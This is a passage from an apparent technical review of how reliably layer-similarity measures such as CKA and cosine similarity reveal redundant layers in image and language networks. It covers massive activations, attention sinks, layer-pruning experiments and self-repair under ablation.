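In their 2020 study of image networks, Nguyen and colleagues used the component formula to find what the layers in an aligned group had in common. Within a group, the first component explained a large fraction of the variance, and a map of how well the layers' first components matched looked much like the CKA map. Removing the first component from every layer nearly erased the bright square in the CKA map. In networks without an aligned group, the first component explained little of the variance. It remained unclear why the dominant component was almost the same throughout a group but completely different in a second network of the same design trained from another random start.

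In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) measured how far each test image lay along the first component in residual networks 164 convolutions deep, trained on CIFAR-10. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median, and the same few stood out even in layers far apart in the group of similar layers. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random initialization. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the dominant images shared a clear pink background or large dark spots.

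The researchers then kept the networks the same and changed only the images used to compute CKA. When they dropped the 10% of images that lay furthest along the first component, the aligned group disappeared from the heat maps for all three training runs they examined. In one run, dropping 1% of the images (about 100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough.

To check that the background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled whole images with the colour of their top-left pixel. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to plain blue than to the photographs, and much less to plain white. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds did the reverse. Randomly altering colours during training made the aligned groups much fainter.

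Switching to another version of CKA did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried one that compares only the angles between representations, which should stop long vectors from dominating. But the dominant images still clustered together because their vectors point in similar directions. Distance-based versions were also sensitive to these images. With every version, the large squares disappeared once the dominant images were removed.

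The square also appears before the dominant images stop changing. In a 110-convolution network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the heat map already had some structure after the first epoch and hardly changed after epoch 20, but the dominant images kept changing long after that. The network seems to develop a dominant component early in training, before what that component represents is fixed.

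Networks do not need such a component to be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of its variance:

$$\text{penalty} = \alpha \max\!\left(\frac{\lambda^1}{\sum_i \lambda^i} - 0.2,\; 0\right)$$

with $\alpha$ setting its strength. This removed the aligned groups, and average accuracy rose a little in all fourteen configurations they tested. Four of them were:

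| Training images | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 convolutions, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 convolutions, ten times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 convolutions, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 convolutions, standard width | 77.8% | 79.2% |

The gains on the full CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much. The gains on CIFAR-100 and the reduced dataset are clearer, and would make sense if a dominant component takes up capacity the network could otherwise use. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may also affect training in other ways.

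These results weaken the argument that a bright square in a CKA plot means the layers leave the representations of most images unchanged. The probing and deletion experiments on the same kind of network did not rely on CKA, so these results don't weaken their findings.

### Changing CKA without changing the network's behaviour

Extreme inputs can lower CKA as well as raise it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of $n$ representations with a copy in which some of them had moved a long way in one direction. If only one representation $\hat{x}$ moves, then as the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

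$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda^i\right)^2}{\sum_i (\lambda^i)^2}$$

where $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary. With 10,000 inputs, a $D$ of 100 and an $\hat{x}$ of average length, the limit is 0.001. The two sets agree on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, and CKA is practically zero.

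The move doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues also showed that moving a whole class of inputs away from another lowers CKA, even when the same linear classifier still separates the two classes by the same margin. They then optimised trained networks directly for a chosen CKA. According to Klabunde and colleagues, this let Davari's team set the scores between several layers in advance while leaving the network's behaviour almost unchanged.

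CKA can also miss changes that matter. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who removed low-variance components from a layer's representations. Probe accuracy dropped significantly, but CKA barely changed. The example with weights of 100 and 1 shows why. Deleting all ten small components from one layer leaves its CKA with the original at 0.9995, even if those ten held all the information the next layer used.

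Most of these changes are artificial, so they show the limits of what a CKA score guarantees but don't show what trained networks usually do. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough. They prove that if two networks solve a hard task with no more neurons than they need, and their representations match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, then their individual neurons must match as well. But Nguyen and colleagues found the aligned groups in networks that were large for their training data, where the theorem seems least likely to apply because it assumes no spare capacity.

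### The first token in language models

In language models, the extreme input is usually a token. A few tokens in each text, nearly always including the first, develop massive activations, which are thousands of times larger than typical ones. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In most of them, the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers and stayed high until near the last layer.

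They proved that one such token is enough to make a text's representations look compressed. Stack the vectors of all tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix $X$. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$ then satisfies

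$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. When $v$ points along the first token, $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ equals $M + \alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least that large. Since the squared singular values add up to $M + R$, a single direction must account for at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ of the total.

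If the first vector in a 1,000-token text is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length. The entropy that Skean and colleagues used to measure compression is then at most about 0.02 bits, out of a possible 10, even if the other 999 vectors all point in different directions. Skean and colleagues took the dip in entropy in the middle layers as a sign that the model discards irrelevant detail, but the dip could also come from one token that contains almost no information about the text.

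To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The deletion also removed the model's attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in several steps, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers blocked every step.

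This is strong evidence that the compression comes from the massive activation. The massive activation also affects layer similarity whenever CKA includes the first tokens of texts, because a huge vector that stays the same from layer to layer acts as the shared component of weight 100. Scores that use only the last token of each text, like the angular distance that Gromov and colleagues used for pruning, largely avoid the problem.

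### How massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs write extreme values into a few coordinates of the residual stream. The layers after that add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the extreme values persist. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP of layer 2 writes the values and the MLP of layer 31 removes them.

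Any score that gives the first token much weight will therefore show a bright square from layer 2 to layer 31 in that model, regardless of how the layers in between change the rest of the text. The square starts where the model writes one vector and ends where it cancels that vector. The sharp edge at layer 4 of Pythia-12B seems to have a similar cause, since it vanished when Belrose and colleagues left out two coordinates.

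The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves it towards a direction that the early MLP amplifies strongly. Sun and colleagues put nearly every item of each model's vocabulary in first position, and over 98% of them developed massive activations there. The same items rarely did so later in a text. After normalisation, these tokens all have nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues therefore describe them as implicit parameters, fixed numbers that the model can use much as it uses its weights.

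Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations start abruptly. In Qwen3-4B, a single layer produces the massive activation through the combined effect of its MLP and the normalisation before it. After that layer, the first token's vector hardly changes between layers or between texts.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that combine ordinary and linear attention, the token with the largest activation changes from one layer to the next more often than in models with only ordinary attention. Leaving out the first token may therefore not be enough to exclude the extreme activations in these hybrid models.

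### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think that massive activations do more than distort measurements. They propose that a language model works in three phases, with boundaries where the massive activations appear and disappear:

| Phase | Approximate depth | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Attention spreads widely and combines information from many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | The first token becomes huge, and many attention heads attend mostly to it |
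| Refine | 85–100% | Token lengths even out, and attention focuses on a few specific positions |

In the middle phase, a head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because the vector it copies from there is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this stops tokens from blending into one another.

This is a version of the stage view, and its boundaries are easier to locate than those of the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. In Pythia-410M, for example, the massive activation always appeared at layer 5, whatever the text. Linear probes for classification did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, while next-token prediction kept improving to the last layer. These results are compatible with the middle and late phases having different purposes.

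But the phases fit some of the results loosely. In larger models, multiple-choice accuracy read from intermediate layers stayed flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. The rise begins in the middle of the compression phase, far from either boundary. The length of the mixing phase also varies, from a fifth of the network to only the first layer. And since the compression comes almost entirely from the first token, it is not clear that the other tokens' representations are compressed at all. They would have to be for compression to explain why probes do well in that phase.

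### Outlying coordinates and diffusion language models

The average cosine between layers is much less sensitive to an extreme token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token contributes a thousandth of the average, however long its vector is. But a coordinate that is very large in every token can push all the cosines towards 1, as in the earlier example with four inputs. A value that is the same for every token does not affect CKA.

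| What is extreme at both layers | Average cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One token's whole vector | Hardly affected | Close to 1 |
| One coordinate, with the same value in every token | Close to 1 | Not affected |

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found such an outlying coordinate in LLaDA-8B, the model that fills in masked text over several passes. It was up to five times as large as the next largest coordinate, for all tokens throughout the first half of the layers. The average cosine similarity between layers was extremely high almost everywhere, and early layers more than 15 places apart were nearly identical.

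When Conzelmann and colleagues set this coordinate to zero in the similarity calculation, much of the similarity between LLaDA-8B's layers disappeared. They did the same with the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture but predicts text from left to right, and its heat map barely changed.

They also removed each coordinate while the model was running and tested the model on a small set of grade-school math problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, but LLaDA's fell from 83% to 0%, which shows that LLaDA depends on the coordinate that makes its layers look redundant. Without it, LLaDA answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy".

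LLaDA's early layers remained more alike than Llama's even without the outlier, so some of the similarity has another source. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models, one diffusion and one left-to-right, that differed only in the training objective. Models this small are not expected to have such an outlier, and the diffusion model did not. The average cosine among the first four layers was still 0.88 in the diffusion model, compared with 0.82 in the left-to-right model. Among the last four layers, the averages were 0.79 and 0.83, respectively. These differences suggest that the training objective is a cause of similarity in early layers, but they come from only one pair of small models. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model that started from the weights of the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B, kept a similarity pattern almost identical to Qwen's.

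The extra similarity had practical consequences. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed half of each large model's weights, LLaDA did 8.4% better if they removed more from the early layers than from the late ones, while Llama did 8.4% worse. They argue that LLaDA's early layers are overtrained, whereas the curse of depth leaves the late layers of ordinary models undertrained. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on a theory linking the distribution of a layer's singular values to how much the layer has learned. If they are right, the same high cosine similarity can result from too much training in one model and too little in another.

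### What survives the objection

One reply is that extreme inputs are not necessarily errors. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the dominant component reflects "real and simple dataset statistics", since background colour is a real property of photographs. This is a fair point about the component, but it doesn't help the three views much. If a network strongly marks blue backgrounds and carries that mark through fifty layers, we learn little from this about what those layers do with the objects in the pictures.

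Massive activations may also be useful. LLaDA-8B collapses without its outlier, which shows that a trained model can depend on one completely. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token has a function but that models rely on it too much. They weakened some of the coordinates that attention receives, which made the first token's direction less rigid. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores on five question-answering benchmarks without further training, though by less than one percentage point each.

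Deleting the massive activation from a trained Llama 3 8B destroys its attention sinks, but models trained from scratch can learn to form sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation. Adding a normalisation after each attention and MLP part cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Both models still formed attention sinks.

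In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found evidence that the rest of the geometry matters too. They compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and tried to predict which would soon form an attention sink. Their predictions improved when they included measures of how variation was spread over directions, even after they accounted for the size and concentration of activations. In Qwen3, ten prompts formed a sink at layer 3 and forty at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference in timing. The strength of the prediction varied between sets of prompts, and the improvement was no longer clearly different from zero on 372 new Qwen3 prompts.

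Ordinary tokens show the similarity as well. The heat map of Llama-3.1-8B was almost the same without its largest coordinate, and it averaged over all tokens, so the first token hardly affected it. Liu and colleagues found that 99.6% of tokens change by similar amounts throughout the middle layers of Pythia-410m. The similarity between neighbouring layers in ordinary language models is therefore not a by-product of a few extreme tokens. But residual connections raise per-token cosine almost automatically, so it is better evidence that aligned groups exist than for any account of why they exist. This argument doesn't apply to the image networks that Nguyen and colleagues examined, where the squares disappeared when the dominant images were removed.

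### What a similarity measurement should report

A heat map is much easier to interpret alongside the share of variance that the first component explains at each layer and a second map that leaves this component out. If the square remains in the second map, many directions support it. Researchers can also drop the most extreme 1% and 10% of inputs, or the first token and other tokens with massive activations, and show whether the pattern changes. For cosine similarity, they can leave out the largest coordinates and subtract the mean. Because cosine and CKA react to different kinds of outlier, using both would catch problems that one alone would miss.

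CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA approaches 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. If two layers of $p$ neurons contain only independent random numbers, their score on $n$ inputs is about $p/(n+p)$. With 4,096 neurons, a common width for language models of around 8 billion parameters, the score is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. A corrected version of CKA has an expected score near zero in both cases. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists this bias as a known problem with CKA, so a paper should state which version it used and on how many inputs.

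When researchers train their own networks, several training runs are worth the extra computation. After a single run of the 164-convolution network, blue backgrounds would have seemed special.

A different measure may help, but these checks are still needed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested how well several measures track differences in network behavior. Orthogonal Procrustes did well on most of the tests. It rotates one set of representations to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. But no measure was consistently the best in the wider set of comparisons that Klabunde and colleagues reviewed.

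## Whether similarity predicts the effect of removing a layer

Suppose a network's state has two coordinates. The first is 100, and nothing later in the network reads it. The second is −1, and the network answers "no" when it is negative and "yes" when it is positive. One layer changes the second coordinate to +1. The cosine between that layer's input and output is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 100 + (-1) \cdot 1}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 0.9998$$

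and deleting the layer reverses the answer. Another layer might instead change the first coordinate from 100 to −100. Its cosine is −0.9998, about as low as a cosine can go, and deleting it makes no difference to the answer.

The redundancy argument assumes that a small change in the residual stream leads to a small change in the output. This example violates this assumption, but it is artificial, so its relevance depends on how closely trained networks resemble it.

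### A proof for transformers

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that the layer that changes its input least can be indispensable to a transformer. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs and any small positive number $\epsilon$, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and whose lowest one-minus-cosine score is $\epsilon$, but which gets every input wrong once the layer with that score is removed.

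A simple version of their construction uses three coordinates. The classifier picks whichever of the first two is larger, and the first is the right answer.

| Step | Representation afterwards | One minus cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

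Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the network ends at (0, 1, 0) and outputs the wrong class. Replacing 100 with a large enough number brings layer 2's score arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction requires a later layer that amplifies a small change and large changes in coordinates that the classifier ignores. Hinostroza and colleagues think both occur in real models, since much of what a language model computes is irrelevant to any one task. That is plausible, but proving that such a network exists doesn't show how common the problem is.

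### Three models, ten tasks and 28 layers

The researchers deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and recorded the change in accuracy on ten datasets, which covered web text, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They tested only the 28 middle layers, excluding the first two and last two, which obviously matter.

Deleting layers that changed their input more tended to cause more damage, but the correlation between cosine score and damage was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage, respectively. Including the four outer layers would probably have strengthened the correlations, because the score correctly predicts the effect of removing them.

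Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by each measure, separately for every model and task, and report that cosine similarity misjudged a layer in 93.8% of cases. This figure makes cosine similarity look worse than it is, because they counted any difference between the two ranks as a misjudgment, even when a layer was ranked 12th by one measure and 13th by the other. By this standard, a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good predictor would often be wrong when removing any of several layers does nearly the same damage. The share of errors they regard as substantial, 53.6%, is more informative, and the correlations are more informative still.

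Similarity sometimes badly underestimates the effect of removing a layer. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes its input, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets, and to chance level on one set of science questions.

### Measuring the damage directly

Their alternative is to delete the layer and see what happens. Let $A$ be the intact model's accuracy on a task, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing. The layer's relevance is

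$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\, 0)}{\max(A - r,\, 0)}$$

A score of 0 means that deleting the layer makes no difference to accuracy, and 1 means that accuracy falls to chance. The score is negative if the model does better without the layer. For example, deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset, though it lowered accuracy by about 6% on a coding dataset. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics dataset and 1% on the coding dataset. Cosine scores, by contrast, look nearly the same across datasets.

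Hinostroza and colleagues then used both measures to choose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B. They removed a quarter of the layers, one at a time, and recomputed the scores after each removal. The intact model averaged 70.0% on eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Data used to choose the layers | Accuracy after choosing by accuracy | Accuracy after choosing by cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own training examples | 67.5% | 59.5% |
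| A mixture from all eight tasks | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Web text | 50.2% | about 60% |

The last row favours cosine similarity, because measuring damage on the wrong data gave a worse model than ignoring the task altogether. Cosine similarity is also much faster, taking about nine minutes on average for this pruning job compared with 4.6 hours for measuring damage. It is a tolerable rule of thumb for someone who needs a smaller model and doesn't know what it will be used for, but it is poor evidence of what a particular layer does.

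The rule of thumb also fails unpredictably. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ShortGPT's cosine-based method to delete more and more layers from three models. Llama-2-7B got worse fairly gradually, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after a certain number of deletions. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because cosine similarity ignores the size of the change a layer makes, so they combined it with a measure of that size. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-2-7B kept 91.4% of its average score under the combined method, compared with 88.5% under ShortGPT.

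But size can't be the main thing the cosine is missing. In the example at the start of this section, the decisive update has a squared length of 4 and the irrelevant one 40,000, so a measure of size would make the same mistake as the cosine. Part of the improvement may come from how they balanced the two measures. They tried different balances and kept the one with the lowest perplexity after pruning, which brings in information about the damage pruning does.

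### Removable for which purpose?

In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) question whether a fixed set of redundant layers exists. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, choosing the layers with seven search methods and two criteria. The criteria were perplexity on web text and how strongly the model favoured the right answers to commonsense questions over the wrong ones. The table shows the results of the simplest search, which ranks layers by the damage from deleting each one alone and removes the seven lowest. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of text, and accuracy over six multiple-choice tasks.

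| Model | Criterion | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intact | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| | Web text | 21.0 | 59.3% |
| | Commonsense answers | 166 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| | Web text | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| | Commonsense answers | 7,165 | 55.4% |

Choosing layers by perplexity on web text mostly removed a continuous run in the middle-to-late part of the network, while choosing them by the commonsense criterion spread the deletions more widely. In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal did the least harm by the commonsense criterion were essential for predicting ordinary text.

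This counts against redundancy as a fixed property of a model. If a layer were redundant because of its weights alone, it would be redundant whatever one used the model for, and any reasonable criterion should find it. Instead, the best set of $M$ layers to remove,

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S| = M} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\, \text{model without } S),$$

depends on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the data $\mathcal{D}$ as well as on the model. "This layer is redundant" is then an incomplete statement, like "this tool is unnecessary" without a job in mind.

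Kim and colleagues changed the data and the objective together, so we can't tell which matters more, and they used one random seed and 64 calibration examples. Different search methods also chose different layers under the same criterion. On Qwen3-8B with the web-text criterion, typically only about a third of the layers chosen by at least one of two methods were chosen by both, so some of the difference between criteria must be noise from the search. The criterion also affected accuracy much less than perplexity. Changing it moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 percentage points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. Still, the differences in perplexity are too large to dismiss as the result of choosing between nearly equivalent sets of layers.

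Even the similarity scores can depend on the data. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B by ShortGPT's score. The four layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs were 20, 17, 21 and 18 on books, but 2, 3, 1 and 5 on competition mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten most similar layers were the same on both, in a slightly different order.

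### Mathematics and long answers

As the ShortGPT results showed, removing layers affects multiple-choice accuracy less than perplexity. In an extreme case, the pruned Qwen3-8B above had a perplexity of 7,165 but still chose the right answer 55% of the time. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, found a similar pattern in a small model that mixes ordinary and linear attention. Deleting its six ordinary attention layers gave an average accuracy of 21.0% and a perplexity of 625. Deleting six random layers gave almost the same accuracy, 20.6%, but an average perplexity of 41,154. That average is so high almost entirely because one trial removed the first layer; the other four trials averaged 350. Accuracy was already too low to reflect the difference.

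Removing layers reduces accuracy much more on tasks that require the model to write out a solution. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then retrained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions that the intact model had written to the GSM8K training problems, and accuracy recovered to 51.5% at best. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% when seven layers were removed, and recovered to 65.2% after retraining. On multiple-choice tasks, a Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed kept about 90% of its original accuracy after retraining on general instructions.

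Written solutions suffer more partly because errors build up, as Men and colleagues suspected. If a deletion caused one fatal error per thousand tokens, a one-token answer would avoid one 99.9% of the time, but a 5,000-token solution would do so less than 1% of the time. Pruned models also lose some ability to do arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need only a single-digit answer. Pruning reduced its accuracy from 96% to 37%, and retraining raised it only to 74%. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

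Deleting a single layer could also damage specific abilities. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code with far more mismatched brackets. The layers that mattered most for mathematics and code differed between models. Removing one layer usually did little harm to summaries of news articles, although ShortGPT's deletion of many layers had ruined the summaries from two 7B models.

Wang and colleagues tested models that reason at length before they answer. As they deleted more layers from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24 was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. When allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, the model solved about 45% of the problems with one layer removed and 15% with two, averaged over three pruning methods. In many of the failures, the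 model repeated itself in a loop. Some 30-token phrase appeared at least ten times in 10% of the intact model's answers, in 40% after ShortGPT removed one layer, and in 100% after it removed two. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops, but models missing two or three layers were still much less accurate than the intact model.

Some of the loss in reasoning ability after layers are removed comes from deleting the wrong layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by accuracy instead of similarity, Llama-3-8B lost little on GSM8K after two deletions, and it kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with 22% of its layers gone. These findings are evidence against the view that reasoning needs every layer, which is roughly what many people conclude from the steep losses that Gromov and colleagues found on mathematics.

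### Speech and 3D vision

Models that process speech often pass the output of a speech encoder to an ordinary language model. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) used the angular distance of Gromov and colleagues to choose which layers to remove from the language model in six such systems, in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. With retraining, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 43.8% of its layers before its rate of wrongly transcribed words rose by more than a quarter. Without retraining, the error rate rose sharply.

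Moumen and colleagues used similarity to choose which layers to remove for transcription and translation. The similarities hardly changed between tasks, so this method selected nearly the same layers for both. Their finding that the same layers were removable for both tasks seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but it doesn't show that choosing layers by the damage to each task would have led to the same set.

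One comparison by Moumen and colleagues tests fairly directly whether similar layers are easier to remove. Fine-tuning the attention in Qwen2.5-7B for speech made its layers more alike, yet they could remove only 17.9% of the layers before the increase in errors crossed their threshold, compared with 28.6% without fine-tuning. They suggest that the layers had come to depend on each other in ways that angular distance doesn't capture. However, the fine-tuned model also started with fewer errors, so a smaller absolute increase was enough to cross the threshold.

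Similarity predicts the effect of removing layers much better in the VGGT family, vision models that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several photographs. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* reports the effect of deleting every run of consecutive layers from the part that combines the views, a total of 3,018 deletions across three models with 36 or 48 such layers. The removable layers formed a broad region early in the network and a narrower one near the end, while deleting the layers between these regions did much more harm. This pattern held for indoor and outdoor scenes, whether error was measured in camera position or in shape, and it is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern in language models.

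In one of the models, the correlation between the damage and the cosine similarity across the deleted run was above 0.9, and the correlation with CKA was about as high. These figures are not comparable with the weak correlations for language models, because the runs varied in length from one layer to the whole stack. A longer run will usually both change the representation more and do more damage when deleted, so length alone would produce a high correlation. A fairer test is to fix the number of layers to delete and use CKA to choose which ones. In two of the three models, these choices were nearly as good as those based on measured damage, but in the original VGGT they fell behind beyond 16 deletions. So similarity can help predict which layers are removable, but one has to check this for each kind of model.

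### Self-repair

Even if removing a layer harmed performance on no task, that would not prove the layer had been doing nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage layers to back each other up.

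Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding what the head had contributed. They identified two of the mechanisms: a few late neurons that normally suppress a prediction suppress it less once it is weaker, and the final normalisation rescales whatever remains.

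Rescaling can hide part of a component's contribution when that component is deleted. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 into separate coordinates, and the score of the right answer is the sum of the two coordinates after the vector is normalised to length 1. The intact score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If we delete the first component, normalisation raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1.0, so the score is 1.0. The score falls by only 0.4, although the deleted component contributed 0.6 and the other component still writes 4.

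Retraining after pruning makes the effect of removing a layer even harder to see. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a random quarter of a model's layers, and after retraining it performed almost as well as models in which they had chosen the layers to remove by accuracy or by cosine. The choice mattered more when they removed half the layers. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy, the retrained models scored 42.2 when the layers were chosen by accuracy, 31.2 by cosine and 20.5 at random. If a random quarter of the layers is dispensable after retraining, good performance after retraining is very weak evidence of whether the removed layers were doing anything before.

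### Deleting layers together

The damage from a set of deletions often differs from the sum of the damage from each one alone. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the damage from deleting everything in the set $S$ at once, and compare it with that sum:

$$\rho(S) = \frac{\Delta(S)}{\sum_{l \in S} \Delta(\{l\})}$$

If the members of $S$ back each other up, $\rho$ is above 1, because deleting one at a time leaves the backup in place. If they work independently, $\rho$ is about 1. If the damage from deleting them overlaps, $\rho$ is below 1.

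| Model | Deleted together | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Eleven attention heads that copy names, including backups | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 small | The same number of random heads | about 1 |
| Model in *Accordion* | Layers 13, 14 and 15 | 0.15 |
| Model in *Accordion* | Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 1.01 |
| VGGT family | Two separate runs in the removable regions | about 1 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the end. When these heads are disabled, other heads take over and heads that oppose the answer weaken, according to the review of self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deleting the main heads and their backups together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, out of an original 2.57. The drops from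 deleting the eleven heads one at a time add up to only 0.67, about half as much.

*Accordion* (2026), a paper on running a language model at variable depth, reports the opposite for neighbouring layers. Deleting layers 13 to 15 together raised the loss by 0.0012, while the increases from deleting each layer separately add up to about 0.008. On average, deleting just one raised the loss more than twice as much as deleting all three. Backups can't explain this, and neither can the simple averaging model, in which the damage grows faster than the number of layers deleted. A likely reason is that each layer depends on its neighbours, so removing one makes the others' outputs wrong, while removing all three avoids the mismatch. These increases in loss are tiny compared with those in the pruning experiments above, so the pattern may not carry over to models in which deletions raise the loss more.

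Hinostroza and colleagues likewise saw a layer's relevance rise or fall as they removed others. Ranking layers by the effect of removing each one alone can therefore overstate the harm of removing several together, as it would for layers 13 to 15, or understate it, as it would for the name-copying heads.

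## Whether similar layers compute the same function

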